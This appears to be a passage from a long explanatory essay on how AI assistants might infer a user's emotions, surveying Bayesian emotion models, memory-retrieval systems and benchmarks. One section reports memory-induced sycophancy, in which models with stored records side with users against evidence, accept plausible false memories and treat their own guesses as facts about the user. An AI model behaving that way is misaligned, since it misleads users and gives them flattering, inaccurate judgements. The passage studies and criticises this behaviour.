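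These coefficients are sensitivities, but Ong and colleagues fitted one set for each emotion, using pooled data from all participants and spins. Their model therefore describes how observers imagine a typical player.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the prize could be inferred from the player's emotions. A grey square hid where the wheel had stopped, and 122 participants saw only the player's emotions, displayed as sliders, and judged how likely each of the three prizes was. The researchers calculated the same probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the size of each sector as the prior and the equations from the first experiment as the forward model. The calculated probabilities correlated with the participants' judgements at 0.81. The judgements of two random halves of the participants correlated at only 0.90, so there was little room for improvement.

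The participants inferred the event, not anything about the player. An observer who could see the prize could use the same rule to infer one player's coefficients from his reactions over many spins. Ong and colleagues did not do this, but an assistant would have to do it to learn Dana's profile.

An agent would also have no slider ratings to learn from, only people's faces, words and silences. Ong and colleagues ran two further experiments on how people combine such cues with what they know of the event. Their formula multiplies the probability of each emotion given the face by its probability given the prize, then divides by how common the emotion is. A cue that fits many emotions equally well has little influence on the result. When the formula combined faces and prizes, its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.81, compared with 0.73 for a model using only the face and 0.69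 for one using only the prize.

Words were harder to combine with knowledge of the prize. Participants rated a player's happiness at 2.66 when they knew only that he had said "dang". They rated it at 8.18 when they knew only that he had won a particular good prize, and at 8.75 when they knew he had won that prize and said "dang", presumably because they took the word as a joke or an exaggeration. A formula that treats "dang" as a separate piece of bad news cannot explain the higher rating.

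An agent that combines cues to estimate someone's mood can go wrong if it also learns from those estimates. Dana's "Thanks, noted" fits almost any feeling, so a sensible estimate of her mood will rest mainly on what the assistant already expected. If the assistant then records that estimate as an observed reaction and updates her profile with it, it counts its own expectation as evidence. After twenty polite replies, it could be very confident about Dana without having learned anything about her. It should update the profile from the words themselves, which in this case would hardly change it.

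### Preferences behind a choice

A choice can also reveal what somebody cares about, before there is any reaction to observe. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) used a British game show in which two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would never do better by splitting, yet about half of the contestants split.

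The forward model therefore gives each imaginary player several preferences. Leaving out some refinements, such as a logarithm that makes each extra dollar count for less, the value of an outcome is:

value = a × money won − b × amount ahead of the other player − c × amount behind the other player

The player averages this value over what the opponent might do and tends to pick the better option. In an invented example with a $100 pot, two players each think their opponent will split with probability 0.8. The first has weights a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and c = 0.5. Splitting is worth 0.8 × 45 − 0.2 × 50 = 26 to her, and stealing is worth 0.8 × (90 − 10) = 64, so she steals. The second has a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = 0.5. Splitting is worth 10 to him and stealing is worth −8, because he dislikes coming out ahead more than he likes the money, so he splits.

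Because the show has an audience, the full model adds three weights for how much the player wants others to think well of his motives. The model must then use Bayes' rule to estimate six preference weights and one belief about the opponent from a single choice. Houlihan and colleagues rightly call this problem ill-posed, since many combinations would lead to the same choice. The prior narrows the possibilities, and the model's inferences resembled those of human observers. Both inferred that a player who split cared less about money and was more averse to an unfair advantage than a player who stole.

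The model then uses these estimates to appraise the result of the game by what the player got, how this compares with what he expected, and what would have happened if he or his opponent had chosen differently. It translates the appraisals into 20 emotions, using weights learned from the predictions of 554 people. Envy, for example, rises when a player who hates being behind ends up further behind than he expected.

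The test used 20 new players, each presented with a photograph and a short description, such as a software engineer at Google or a city councilman about to run for the State Senate. Another 1,512 people predicted how these players would feel. Houlihan and colleagues compared the model's predictions with people's using a concordance coefficient, where 1 means the two are identical. They also tested two cut-down versions of the model.

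| Version of the model | Agreement on emotions overall | Agreement on how each player differs from the average player |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Learns nothing from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Players care only about money | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The version that learned nothing from the choice still scored 0.762 overall, although it was almost useless at telling one player from another. Most of the overall score comes from predicting how people generally react to winning, losing and betrayal. A developer who tested an assistant only on overall agreement could easily conclude that it had learned what Dana is sensitive to, when it had only learned how presenters generally react.

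Even the 0.439 comes from profiles of 20 stereotypes rather than of individuals. The researchers built the profiles from other participants' ratings, based on photograph, job and choice, of what each player cared about. Participants thought the engineer minded being taken advantage of more than the councilman did, so the model, like people, predicted more envy for the engineer after a betrayal. None of the profiles drew on a player's own reactions, and the constructed players had no feelings to check the predictions against. Houlihan and colleagues say they tested how closely the model matched observers' predictions, not how accurate it was. The model would therefore score well for repeating any mistake observers made about engineers.

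### A patient prone to regret

In *Empathy in Explanation*, Collins, Chandra and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to another person's sensitivity once they know about it. Participants played a doctor whose patient had a fatal disease and asked why he had it. The possible causes were a virus and heavy drinking in youth, and participants could mention either, both or neither. The patient was either confident or insecure about his past decisions. He had only days to live and had given up alcohol long ago, so the doctor's answer could not change his future behavior. The 12 scenarios varied the patient's temperament, the true causes and how the causes combined.

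The researchers recruited 125 people and excluded the 25 who failed a quiz about the disease. About half of the participants said they considered the patient's temperament. These "tactful" participants mentioned both causes 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the "candid" ones. When an insecure patient had the virus and had also drunk too much, the tactful participants tended to mention only the virus.

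In the model, the doctor weighs how well an explanation accounts for the illness, whether it leaves a false impression about the other cause, and how much regret it will produce. The regret term depends on how likely the patient now thinks it is that he would have fallen ill even without drinking. The less likely this seems to him, the more he has to regret. (The published equation subtracts this probability as a cost, which would penalise the comforting explanation. The results make sense only with the sign reversed.)

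For the tactful participants, the full model explained 84% of the variation in the explanations, and a version without regret explained 58%. For the candid participants, both versions explained 96%. Collins and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 120 new participants and replaced alcohol with milk. For the tactful participants, the gap narrowed to 76% with regret and 70% without, though the version with regret still did better in a statistical test. A smaller gap is what one would expect if people find it hard to imagine much regret over milk.

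The model captures little about individual patients. It distinguishes only two types, and the doctor learns a patient's type from the medical records rather than inferring it from how the patient behaves. The researchers also fitted the model's weights to the tactful and candid groups as a whole, and because the patients were fictional, they could not check whether the tactful explanations would have spared anyone regret.

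The model's weight on regret is also ambiguous. The model calculates the same amount of regret for an insecure patient as for a confident one before applying the weight, so the weight has to cover both how badly the patient would take the news and how much the doctor minds. A participant's choice of explanation shows only the product of these two factors. For tactful participants, the weight was 15.12 with the insecure patient and close to zero with the confident one. For candid participants, it was close to zero with both, but they may have understood that the insecure patient would suffer and still have believed that doctors should tell patients everything.

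### Two profiles that fit the same reaction

The assistant has the same problem with Dana. In the worked example, the strength of the event (0.7) times her sensitivity (0.9) gave the arousal part of her reaction, 0.63. If the assistant observes only the 0.63, it can't work out her sensitivity, because a sensitivity of 0.7 and an event of strength 0.9 would produce the same reaction. Dana might be easily stirred by a moderate event, or she might be a calmer person having a very bad morning. Statisticians would say that her sensitivity is not identified, because different values of it fit the data equally well.

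More reactions of the same kind do not help the assistant separate Dana's sensitivity from the events. If she later reacts to something else with 0.315, this fits a sensitivity of 0.9 and an event value of 0.35, or a sensitivity of 0.7 and an event value of 0.45. However many reactions the assistant records, it can always lower the sensitivity and raise all the event values to compensate. It needs information about one of the two factors alone.

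| What the assistant finds out next | If Dana's sensitivity is 0.9 | If it is 0.7 | Does this settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her reaction to an identical event | 0.63 | 0.63 | No |
| Her answer to "How worked up are you?" | 0.63 | 0.63 | No |
| Her reaction to an event of known strength 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |
| How a colleague with a known sensitivity of 0.4 reacted to the moved meeting | 0.28 | 0.36 | Yes |
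| Her answer to "Feelings aside, how big an upheaval was this?" | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes, if she and the assistant use the same scale |

Asking her how she feels is therefore a good way to find out how she feels today, but not how sensitive she is. To learn her sensitivity, the assistant would do better to ask about the event or how she usually reacts: "Would a change like this normally bother you, or was today unusual?" A careless reply or a bad night's sleep could also hide differences as small as those in the table, so in practice the assistant would need several such observations.

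Without any of them, Bayes' rule still gives an answer, but it comes from the prior. If both sensitivities are equally common and events of strength 0.7 are three times as common as events of strength 0.9, the assistant will conclude that there is a 75% chance that Dana's sensitivity is 0.9. This is a reasonable estimate for people in general, but it would be the same for anyone who reacted with 0.63, and more similar reactions to the same kind of event would not make it any more specific to Dana.

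Ong and Houlihan avoided the problem by using events with a known dollar value. A $60 prize is worth $60 whoever wins it, so any remaining difference in reaction must come from something else. A moved meeting has no dollar value, and in Overturf's design the assistant sets its strength with its own appraisal. If the assistant overrates every event by the same factor, its predictions will still be correct. For example, if it scores the moved meeting at 0.9 instead of 0.7, it will learn a sensitivity of 0.7 instead of 0.9, and the two errors will cancel in every later prediction. The errors no longer cancel if the assistant overrates only some kinds of events. If it has learned the 0.7 from moved meetings and then correctly scores a cancelled trip at 0.5, it will predict a reaction of 0.35 when Dana's will be 0.45.

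### Someone who likes being alone

People differ in whether they welcome an event, as well as in how strongly they react to it. The Emotional Genome's formula for cognitive empathy can't represent this difference with positive multipliers, and all the sample multipliers on Overturf's Scuttle Labs page are positive. Suppose the assistant appraises an evening alone at a valence of −0.7. A multiplier of 0.9 changes this to −0.63 and a multiplier of 0.1 changes it to −0.07, but no positive multiplier can make the valence positive. The formula can then represent someone who dreads solitude or barely notices it, but not someone who has been looking forward to it all week.

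A negative multiplier for valence would fix this evening and spoil most others. If the solitary person's multiplier is −0.8, the evening alone comes out at +0.56, but a compliment that the assistant scores at +0.6 comes out at −0.48. She would have to enjoy insults too. The sign needs to depend on what the event contains, which means giving the person a separate weight for each feature:

valence = (weight for solitude × amount of solitude) + (weight for praise × amount of praise) + …

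One person might have a weight of −0.7 for solitude and another +0.6, while both have positive weights for praise. Ong's equation for happiness and Houlihan's values both have this form, and the assistant can use Bayes' rule to estimate such weights from reactions, just as it estimates multipliers. These weights require a much longer profile. The Emotional Genome needs at most eight multipliers per person, but there is no obvious limit to the number of features a person may like or dislike. The assistant must see her react to each feature or guess her reaction from similar ones.

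In Overturf's wider design, agents have a stock of energy that interaction restores in extraverts and drains in introverts. Once an agent's capacity for company runs out, it begins to find company unpleasant. This could distinguish someone who dreads an evening alone from someone who needs one, but his formula for cognitive empathy includes only the other person's sensitivities, not her energy or temperament. Low energy also raises an agent's sensitivity to arousal. The identification problem recurs here, because an observer who ignored energy would mistake a tired person for an excitable one.

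Some people expect the same activity to feel good to one person and bad to another. *Intuitive Theories of Cognition on Affect and Risk Preferences* reports that one large group of participants associated paying attention and seeking information with positive emotions in optimists and negative emotions in pessimists. Another large group thought these activities were unpleasant for everybody. The finding is about what people believe, not how optimists and pessimists feel. It still matters for building an agent with a humanlike theory of emotion, because people evidently hold more than one such theory. A profile made of positive multipliers can't express the first group's theory, because it can change the strength of an emotion but can't turn a positive emotion into a negative one.

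### Goals, beliefs and expectations

Even if the weights had the right signs, the formula would still contain "my genome", so the assistant would still project its own appraisal onto Dana. *Towards Empathetic Planning* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2019) similarly criticizes the Golden Rule for assuming that other people want to be treated the way we do.

Shvo and McIlraith give the example of Alice, who has agoraphobia and panic attacks and walks to work because she fears crowded buses. A planner that minimises travel time would put her on the bus, while one given only the information that she is highly sensitive to crowds would leave her walking. But a nearly empty bus runs along a similar route, and Alice either has not heard of it or believes that it is always full. To help her, the planner needs to represent her goal (getting to work), her fear and her mistaken belief, and keep that belief separate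 from its own information. It does this in a formal logic, storing statements of the form "Alice believes that the bus is crowded". To plan from her perspective, it uses only those statements and treats her beliefs as true. It passes their test of empathy for a task if the best plans it finds this way are the ones Alice would find herself.

They assume that the planner already has a good approximation of Alice's preferences and leave open how it would get one. Houlihan's model goes further by inferring a player's preferences and a belief together from what the player does. This works because the researchers knew the rules of the game and listed in advance what a player might care about. Spite is not on the list, so the model would classify a player who stole out of spite as greedy. Houlihan and colleagues acknowledge that most real social situations are much harder to break down this way.

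Dana's goals could make the event good news instead of bad. If she has been hoping to leave early, she will welcome the ten o'clock meeting, and her sensitivity to change only affects how pleased she is. Her beliefs determine whom she blames. If she knows that a client insisted on the new time, she may not blame the manager. Her expectations also matter, as they did for the gamblers. If a colleague warned her yesterday that the meeting might move, the change will shock her much less.

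An assistant that models only sensitivities will record these differences as sensitivities. Suppose it scores the moved meeting at 0.7 and infers from Dana's reaction of 0.63 that her sensitivity is 0.9. Her sensitivity is actually 0.7, and the event was worth 0.9 to her because she suspected that the manager had moved the meeting so that the director would miss her talk. The next day she learns that the director had asked for the earlier time. When another meeting moves the following week, the assistant predicts 0.63 again, but without the suspicion the event is worth only 0.7 to her and she reacts with 0.49. Asking Dana how big the upheaval was would have corrected the sensitivity estimate, but the assistant would have needed to ask why it bothered her to learn of her suspicion about the director missing her talk.

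## What can stored records of past interactions tell an agent?

Once Dana has explained her suspicion about the director, the assistant can write it down and consult it the next time a meeting is moved. It doesn't need a full profile of her sensitivities as long as it can find the right record and judge how far the old case applies to the new one.

Programs used stored records long before language models. Case-based reasoning, which Roger Schank, Janet Kolodner and others developed in the early 1980s, solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one, adapting its solution where the two differ, and storing the result. Kolodner's program CYRUS stored events from the life of US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and answered questions about them. In the 2000s, Wan Ching Ho, Kerstin Dautenhahn and Chrystopher Nehaniv gave simulated agents autobiographical memories, which helped them find resources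 they had come across before.

### From an event to an estimate

A memory system writes and indexes a record after an interaction. It then matches a new situation against the index and uses what it finds to estimate the other's feelings.

A useful record of Dana's morning would include what happened, how she reacted (preferably in her own words), why, and when. An example memotion from Scuttle Labs has change at 0.9, valence at −0.7, certainty at 0.2 and power at 0.1, with the world as the cause and attention on the future. These values describe a large, bad and uncertain change that the agent can hardly influence, which sounds like fear. The formula for relational memory implies that the agent keeps a separate set of memotions for each person, but the example has no field for whose emotion it was or how the agent knew about it.

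The index determines how the agent finds the record again. Many current systems use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. To search, the system computes the embedding of the new situation and returns the records whose embeddings are closest. The Emotional Genome uses the eight emotional values as the index instead. A developer can read these values and see why two records matched, but can't interpret the individual numbers in an embedding. Overturf does not say how close two records must be to count as a match.

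The simplest way to turn a record into an estimate is to copy the recorded reaction. In the worked example, the assistant copied Dana's reaction to a slightly milder disruption and was off by 0.13. It could also average several records, giving the closest ones more weight, or correct the old reaction for the difference between the events. Dana's reaction to the earlier event was 0.63, and the change value was 0.7 for that event and 0.8 for the new one. Scaling up gives 0.63 × 0.8 ÷ 0.7 = 0.72, which is exactly right. This correction assumes that Dana's reaction is proportional to the change value. It is equivalent to dividing 0.63 by 0.7 to get her sensitivity of 0.9, then applying that to the new event. An assistant that corrects its records this way is therefore using cognitive empathy, with a profile learned from a single case.

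Assistants built on language models rarely do such arithmetic. They usually insert the retrieved records into the model's prompt as text, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model then estimates the person's feelings from that text, so the estimate can be wrong even when the system has retrieved the right record.

### What makes two situations similar?

Suppose the assistant has three records of Dana among many others. Last week she answered "Great, thanks" to an invitation to a budget meeting. Four months ago, when a client moved a call three hours earlier, she wrote that she was rattled and hated having no time to prepare. Last year her laptop failed ten minutes before a talk, and she said afterwards that she had felt sick with nerves. The record of the client call would be the most useful today, but some searches would not return it.

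A search by topic might return either the client call or the budget invitation, since both are about appointments. A search by recency would return the invitation, and a search by importance would probably return the laptop. Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues published in 2023, combined all three criteria. It scored each memory for relevance to the current situation, recency and importance, with a language model rating the importance, and added up the scores. With invented scores between 0 and 1, this gives:

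| Record | Relevance | Recency | Importance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget invitation | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Client call | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Laptop failure | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The assistant would conclude from the budget invitation that Dana is cheerful about meetings. Different weights would rank a different record first, but none of the three criteria measures whether the old situation would have felt like the new one. Park and colleagues wanted their characters to behave coherently over time, and for that purpose a recent but trivial event may well be the right one to recall.

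Matching by emotional similarity can connect the laptop failure with the moved meeting, although the two descriptions share hardly any words, because in both cases Dana was about to present and suddenly had less control. But the agent first needs to know which emotion to search for. If it computes the current eight values with its own sensitivities, it starts the search with a self-projection.

The worked example shows how badly this can go. The steady assistant's projection of Dana's reaction is (0.24, 0.28, 0.40) for change, arousal and power. Suppose it has records of her reactions to the earlier disruption, (0.63, 0.54, 0.15), and to getting a new desk, (0.27, 0.27, 0.24). The projection is 0.53 from the disruption record and only 0.16 from the desk record. The assistant therefore retrieves the desk record and concludes that the moved meeting bothers Dana about as much as the new desk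 did. The error is 0.58, hardly better than the 0.64 from self-projection without memory.

The assistant could avoid this by indexing each record by the event and storing Dana's reaction as the content. Before any adjustment for personal sensitivities, the moved meeting has the values (0.8, 0.7, 0.5), the earlier disruption (0.7, 0.6, 0.5), and the new desk (0.3, 0.3, 0.8). The moved meeting is now a distance of 0.14 from the disruption and 0.71 from the desk, so the assistant finds the right record. It still relies on its own appraisal of the events, but it no longer has to guess Dana's reaction to look it up.

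### Tests of emotional memory

*PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves memories by both topic and emotional weight. The agent stores a factual record of each significant event and a linked affective record, which includes a salience between 0 and 1 for how much the event matters emotionally. When the agent has to act, it retrieves the ten factual records closest in topic. It also finds the 30 affective records closest in topic and keeps the ten with the highest salience. The topic filter is meant to stop intense but unrelated memories from taking up space in the prompt.

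The researchers tested the agent in three invented conflicts. In one, a teacher called Sara finds a late electricity notice, and her partner Bob says the missed payment is not a big deal. Each scenario came with 15 factual and 36 affective memories, and the researchers marked ten of the affective ones in advance as critical to the conflict. The full system retrieved 93.3% of the critical memories on average, compared with 50.0% for a version that ignored salience and 66.7% for one with a single store, searched only by topic.

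This result was close to inevitable. The topic filter lets through 30 of the 36 affective memories, so selection depends mostly on salience, and the researchers set the salience values themselves. In Sara's scenario, the ten critical memories have values from 0.82 to 0.98 and no other memory exceeds 0.78, so a search that ranks by salience will find any critical memory that gets past the filter.

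One of the memories not marked as critical is that Sara becomes tense when someone says a problem is "not a big deal", which is almost exactly what Bob said. This may be the most useful memory in the store for predicting how Sara will feel about his remark, but a system with a perfect score would have filled all ten places with others.

Five raters then scored 27 of the agent's responses without knowing which version had produced them, judging, for example, whether the response suited the character and whether the action was appropriate. The full system averaged 4.76 out of 5, against 4.62 and 4.60 for the other two. None of the differences between pairs of systems was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pairwise differences in retrieval were not significant either, but with only three scenarios, the pairwise test could not have produced a p-value below 0.25 however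 large the difference. *PsychoAgent* measured retrieval and the perceived quality of responses. The agent was playing Sara, with Sara's own memories, so the study did not test whether it could estimate somebody else's feelings.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, measured perceived empathy. They added emotions to a simulated town of 25 characters modelled on Generative Agents. Their complaint about the original was what they call emotional amnesia, in which two characters argue in the morning and chat pleasantly in the afternoon as though nothing had happened. In *Sentipolis*, each character has a current emotion made up of pleasure, arousal and dominance, and it stores its memories together with the emotion they produced. The current emotion fades with a half-life of two hours:

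emotion after t hours = emotion now × 2^(−t/2)

A character's arousal of 0.6 at 10 a.m. will fall to 0.3 by noon and 0.15 by 2 p.m., unless something else happens. The stored memory keeps its emotional label, so a later encounter can bring the feeling back.

Three language models judged the conversations from 12 simulated hours. Compared with the original design, empathy scores rose by an average of 21.5% when GPT-4o-mini played the characters and 28.3% with GPT-5.2, but fell by 5.6% with Grok-4. Fu and colleagues suggest that Grok-4 may have paid too much attention to its own character's emotional state and too little to its partner's. They did not test this explanation, but any agent with emotions of its own would run that risk.

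The link between emotion and memory may not be what raised the empathy scores. When Fu and colleagues removed one component at a time, they reported lower empathy in the full system than in every reduced version, including the one without that link. However, they label these differences inconsistently, so the direction is uncertain, and they ran this comparison with only one model and one judge. Human annotators also agreed less about empathy (0.575, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether a character's emotions were continuous over time (0.871). Continuity gains were mostly larger than empathy gains, which makes sense because a memory of one's own emotions should provide continuity.

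Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MemEmo*, came closer to testing whether an estimate is correct. They generated fictional users with jobs, health problems, friends and yearly plans, and labelled events in these users' lives with emotions from a list of 49, each at low, medium or high intensity. They then generated conversations between these users and an assistant. A memory system had to extract the emotions from the conversations, update its records when the emotions changed, and answer questions about their history and causes.

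No system did well at all three tasks. Mirix identified more than 90% of emotions correctly in the shorter version of the dataset but did less well at answering questions. Letta was best at deciding when to update a record, and MemOS was best at answering questions. Mem0's accuracy at deciding when to update a record was close to zero because, according to Liu and colleagues, it adds new records without revising old ones. MemoBase often overwrote records that were still correct.

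*MemEmo* checks answers against emotion labels, whereas the ratings in *Sentipolis* have no standard of correctness. The researchers' procedure assigned each label to a fictional user before generating the conversation, so a high score means that a system recovered the assigned emotion. No real person reported how she had felt, and real people often don't write what they feel, as Dana's "Thanks, noted" shows.

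*Mind-Inference for Multi-Turn Emotional Support* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts what it infers about a person into personal factors (emotions, beliefs, intentions and desires) and factual ones (events, causes and results). At each turn of a conversation, the system deletes personal factors that it classifies as outdated and keeps the factual ones, because feelings usually change faster than circumstances. Someone who has lost her job may be frightened at the start of a conversation and calmer by the end, but she is still unemployed.

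The study evaluated the system by how closely its replies overlapped with the reference replies in two collections of support conversations. On one collection, the system scored 22.25 on a standard measure of overlapping word sequences, compared with 19.72 without the memory module. This suggests that the module helped bring its replies closer to the references. The study did not measure retrieval, perceived empathy or the accuracy of the inferred emotions. A reply can closely match the reference even when the system has misjudged how the person feels.

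Deleting old emotions also makes relational memory less useful for prediction. Dana's panic four months ago is little evidence of her mood today, but the record still accurately describes how she reacted when a client moved a call. The assistant needs that record to predict how she will react to the next change. It would do better to keep the emotion with its date and cause, and stop treating it as her current state.

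### No record, the wrong record or an old record

If nobody has ever cancelled one of Dana's trips, the assistant has no record of how she reacts to a cancellation. A nearest-neighbour search will still return the closest record, but the estimate becomes less reliable the more that record differs from the new situation. The assistant should recognise that it has no relevant record and use another method or ask.

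Current memory systems are poor at selecting relevant records. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 test questions built from long conversations involving 20 speakers, whom it treats as an assistant's users. Some questions were unrelated to anything the user had discussed, so the right response left out the user's personal details. On these questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.94 out of 100 without a memory, 77.61 with a simple topic search and 37.97 with the more elaborate system MemU. The memory systems kept returning records that had little to do with the question, which the models then used in their answers.

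Hu and colleagues also asked about events that had never happened but sounded plausible for the user. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting these false memories was 68.45 without a memory system and between 22.20 and 26.80 with one. Having true records about someone apparently made the model more likely to accept a false one. If Dana mentioned "that awful conference in Leeds" for the first time, the assistant might answer as if it remembered how upset she had been.

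A record can also mislead even when it is about the right topic. One group of questions in *OP-Bench* resembled the user's records in wording but was not about the user. The embeddings were often very similar, so a stricter similarity threshold would not have helped much. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 99.60 to 59.00 with the simple search and to 37.40 with MemU.

Two events can look alike but mean different things to the person. Suppose Dana was pleased when an earlier meeting moved forward because she could then catch her train. If the assistant stored only "meeting moved forward, pleased", it will predict that she will be pleased the next time a meeting moves forward. If it also stored her reason, it could check whether she has a train to catch this time. The reason is therefore worth storing, even though it makes the record longer and harder to match.

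Even an accurate record of the same situation can lead to a wrong prediction if the person has since changed. Suppose Dana has given thirty talks since last year and no longer minds presenting at short notice. The assistant may have some records of her dreading it and one or two more recent ones of her feeling calm. Ranking by recency would favour the calm records, while *PsychoAgent*'s ranking by salience would favour the dread, since panic is more memorable than an uneventful morning.

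Retrieving the newer record is not enough if the model also sees the older one and can't tell which to use. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a user's preference has changed during earlier conversations. With the small model Qwen3-8B, a memory system called A-Mem retrieved both the old and the updated preference in 98.57% of cases, but the model answered only 24.06% of those correctly. With Mem0, another memory system, accuracy was 53.06% when the system retrieved only the update and 26.38% when it retrieved both, so the outdated record seems to have lowered accuracy.

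A-Mem did much better on the same task with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scoring 73.35%. The model still scored slightly higher, 77.67%, when it was given the whole conversation instead. These questions were about preferences, and people usually say when their preferences change. Dana is less likely to mention that she has stopped dreading presentations, so the assistant would have to infer it from a few calm reactions, any of which might just reflect a good day.

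### Agreeing too readily

Memory can also make an assistant agree with someone when it should only take her view into account. If Dana has said several times that the manager is out to get her, that is good evidence of how she will feel about the moved meeting, but weak evidence of why the manager moved it. An assistant that confuses the two will correctly estimate her anger but wrongly confirm that the manager meant to slight her.

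Xiang and colleagues call the general problem memory-induced sycophancy. In one test, they asked factual questions after a conversation that had put a related but misleading belief or preference into the stored record of the user. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.33% of the questions correctly without memory and between 56.33% and 63.37% with the seven memory systems they tried. *OP-Bench* scored GPT-4o-mini on not automatically taking the user's side in moral and social dilemmas. Its score fell from 83.40 without memory to between 43.40 and 51.00 with it.

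A memory system with better recall can do worse on these problems. With GPT-4o-mini, MemOS scored 77.92 on a separate recall test, compared with 48.72 for the simple search, but its overall score on *OP-Bench* was 41.86, compared with 55.96 for the simple search. Adding a memory lowered the *OP-Bench* score by 26.2% to 61.1% across all the models and memory systems. That score also counts repetition, such as bringing up the same hobby in every answer, which is tiresome for the user but doesn't show whether the assistant understands her.

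Xiang and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate. When the model had the full conversation, its performance improved by 31.6% on questions where a memory conflicted with the evidence. But its performance fell by 13% to 21% on tasks where it should have used the memory. Asking "Are you sure?" made its answers worse on average. An assistant with a general instruction to distrust its records might stop siding with Dana against the manager, but it might also ignore the record that she hates short notice.

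Stored records about a user can change how an assistant interprets other people's feelings. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models tests of emotional intelligence in which the right answer did not depend on who was asking. Changing the stored user profile systematically changed how the models interpreted the same scenario, and several of the better models were more accurate when the profile described a socially advantaged user. A record about Dana might therefore affect the assistant's estimate of how her colleague feels, although it contains no information about him.

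### When the record is the agent's own guess

*PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy to include deferring to attributes the assistant has only inferred about the user. Such inferences may be wrong, including those about feelings. After the moved meeting, the assistant has Dana's words, "Thanks, noted", and its own projection of how she felt, (0.24, 0.28, 0.40). If it stores the projection as her reaction, it records a guess as a fact about her.

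The next time a meeting is moved, relational memory finds an exact match. The assistant then repeats its own earlier projection, including the error, while appearing to remember Dana. After ten moved meetings and ten polite replies, it has ten identical records, all copied from the first guess.

The error also spreads to cognitive empathy, because the Emotional Genome learns a person's sensitivities from the accumulated records. To recover Dana's sensitivities, the assistant divides each stored reaction by the value of the event:

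(0.24 ÷ 0.8, 0.28 ÷ 0.7, 0.40 ÷ 0.5) = (0.3, 0.4, 0.8)

This is the assistant's own profile. From ten interactions, the assistant has concluded that Dana is exactly as steady as it is. Self-projection, cognitive empathy and relational memory now all give the same answer, so a developer who compared them to check for mistakes would find none.

A true report doesn't help much if the assistant gives it the same weight as every other record. Suppose that at the eleventh moved meeting Dana finally says how she feels, and the assistant records it correctly as (0.72, 0.63, 0.15). The average of the eleven records is about (0.28, 0.31, 0.38), which is 0.59 away from her report. If the assistant had marked the other ten records as guesses, it could have used her report alone.

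None of the four systems is designed to make that distinction. *MemEmo*'s specification requires a system to save the inferred emotion to memory at the end of each turn. *PsychoAgent* stores an affective interpretation of each event. The emotional-support system separates feelings from facts, but it classes both "I'm terrified" and a guess that someone is terrified as personal factors. In *Sentipolis* the problem is different because the emotions in a character's memory are its own. They would correctly record the character's state, but using them to estimate its partner's feelings would be self-projection.

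Amanlou and colleagues recommend that deployed systems show where each memory came from, limit how often they retrieve the same one, and make unsupported memories less salient over time. For Dana, the assistant could keep three separate fields: what happened, what she said or did, and what it guessed she felt. It could then retrieve "Thanks, noted" together with the guess, see that she had never confirmed the guess, and ask her about it.

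## How do current language models estimate what a person feels?

An assistant that runs on a language model guesses what Dana feels by predicting text, which is how it produces all its output. Nobody programmed it with one of Overturf's formulas, so researchers have to find out by experiment which of them, if any, describes it. The model might have internal states that work like emotions and project them onto Dana, which would be self-projection. It might infer what she is like from the conversation, which would be cognitive empathy, or use saved chats, which would be relational memory. It might also predict how people in general would feel about a moved meeting, a method that Overturf's scheme leaves out.

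### Predicting how people in general feel

Language models learn from text that includes novels, diaries and forum posts in which people describe what happened to them and how they felt. A model trained to continue such text can predict that a presenter who loses four hours of preparation will probably be anxious, even if the model has no feelings and has never encountered Dana. This prediction is closer to theory-theory than to simulation because it relies on general knowledge about people, though that knowledge may consist of statistical patterns rather than principles.

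*Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference* (2023) used a language model to show that concepts derived from language alone, without bodily sensation, can help to tell emotions apart in new scenarios. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the internal structure of models as they processed descriptions of situations, and found structure that resembles appraisals. Neither result requires the model itself to react to the situation.

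A population-level prediction is an average over different types of people:

P(reaction | event) = Σ P(reaction | event, type of person) × P(type of person)

In the earlier example, one person in four was reactive, and 80% of reactive people and 20% of steady ones answered a schedule change sharply. An assistant that knew nothing about Dana would put the probability of a sharp answer from her at 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35%, as it would for anyone. Each sharp answer makes it more likely that she is reactive, so the probability of another rises to 54% after the first and 71% after the second.

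A language model could make the same shift without keeping a profile of Dana, because her earlier answers are part of the text it uses to predict the next words. Population-level prediction can therefore turn into something like cognitive empathy during a conversation. The estimate is specific to Dana only to the extent that it would differ for someone else in the same situation.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

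Self-projection requires the model to have reactions of its own. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2026. They studied the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes each piece of text.

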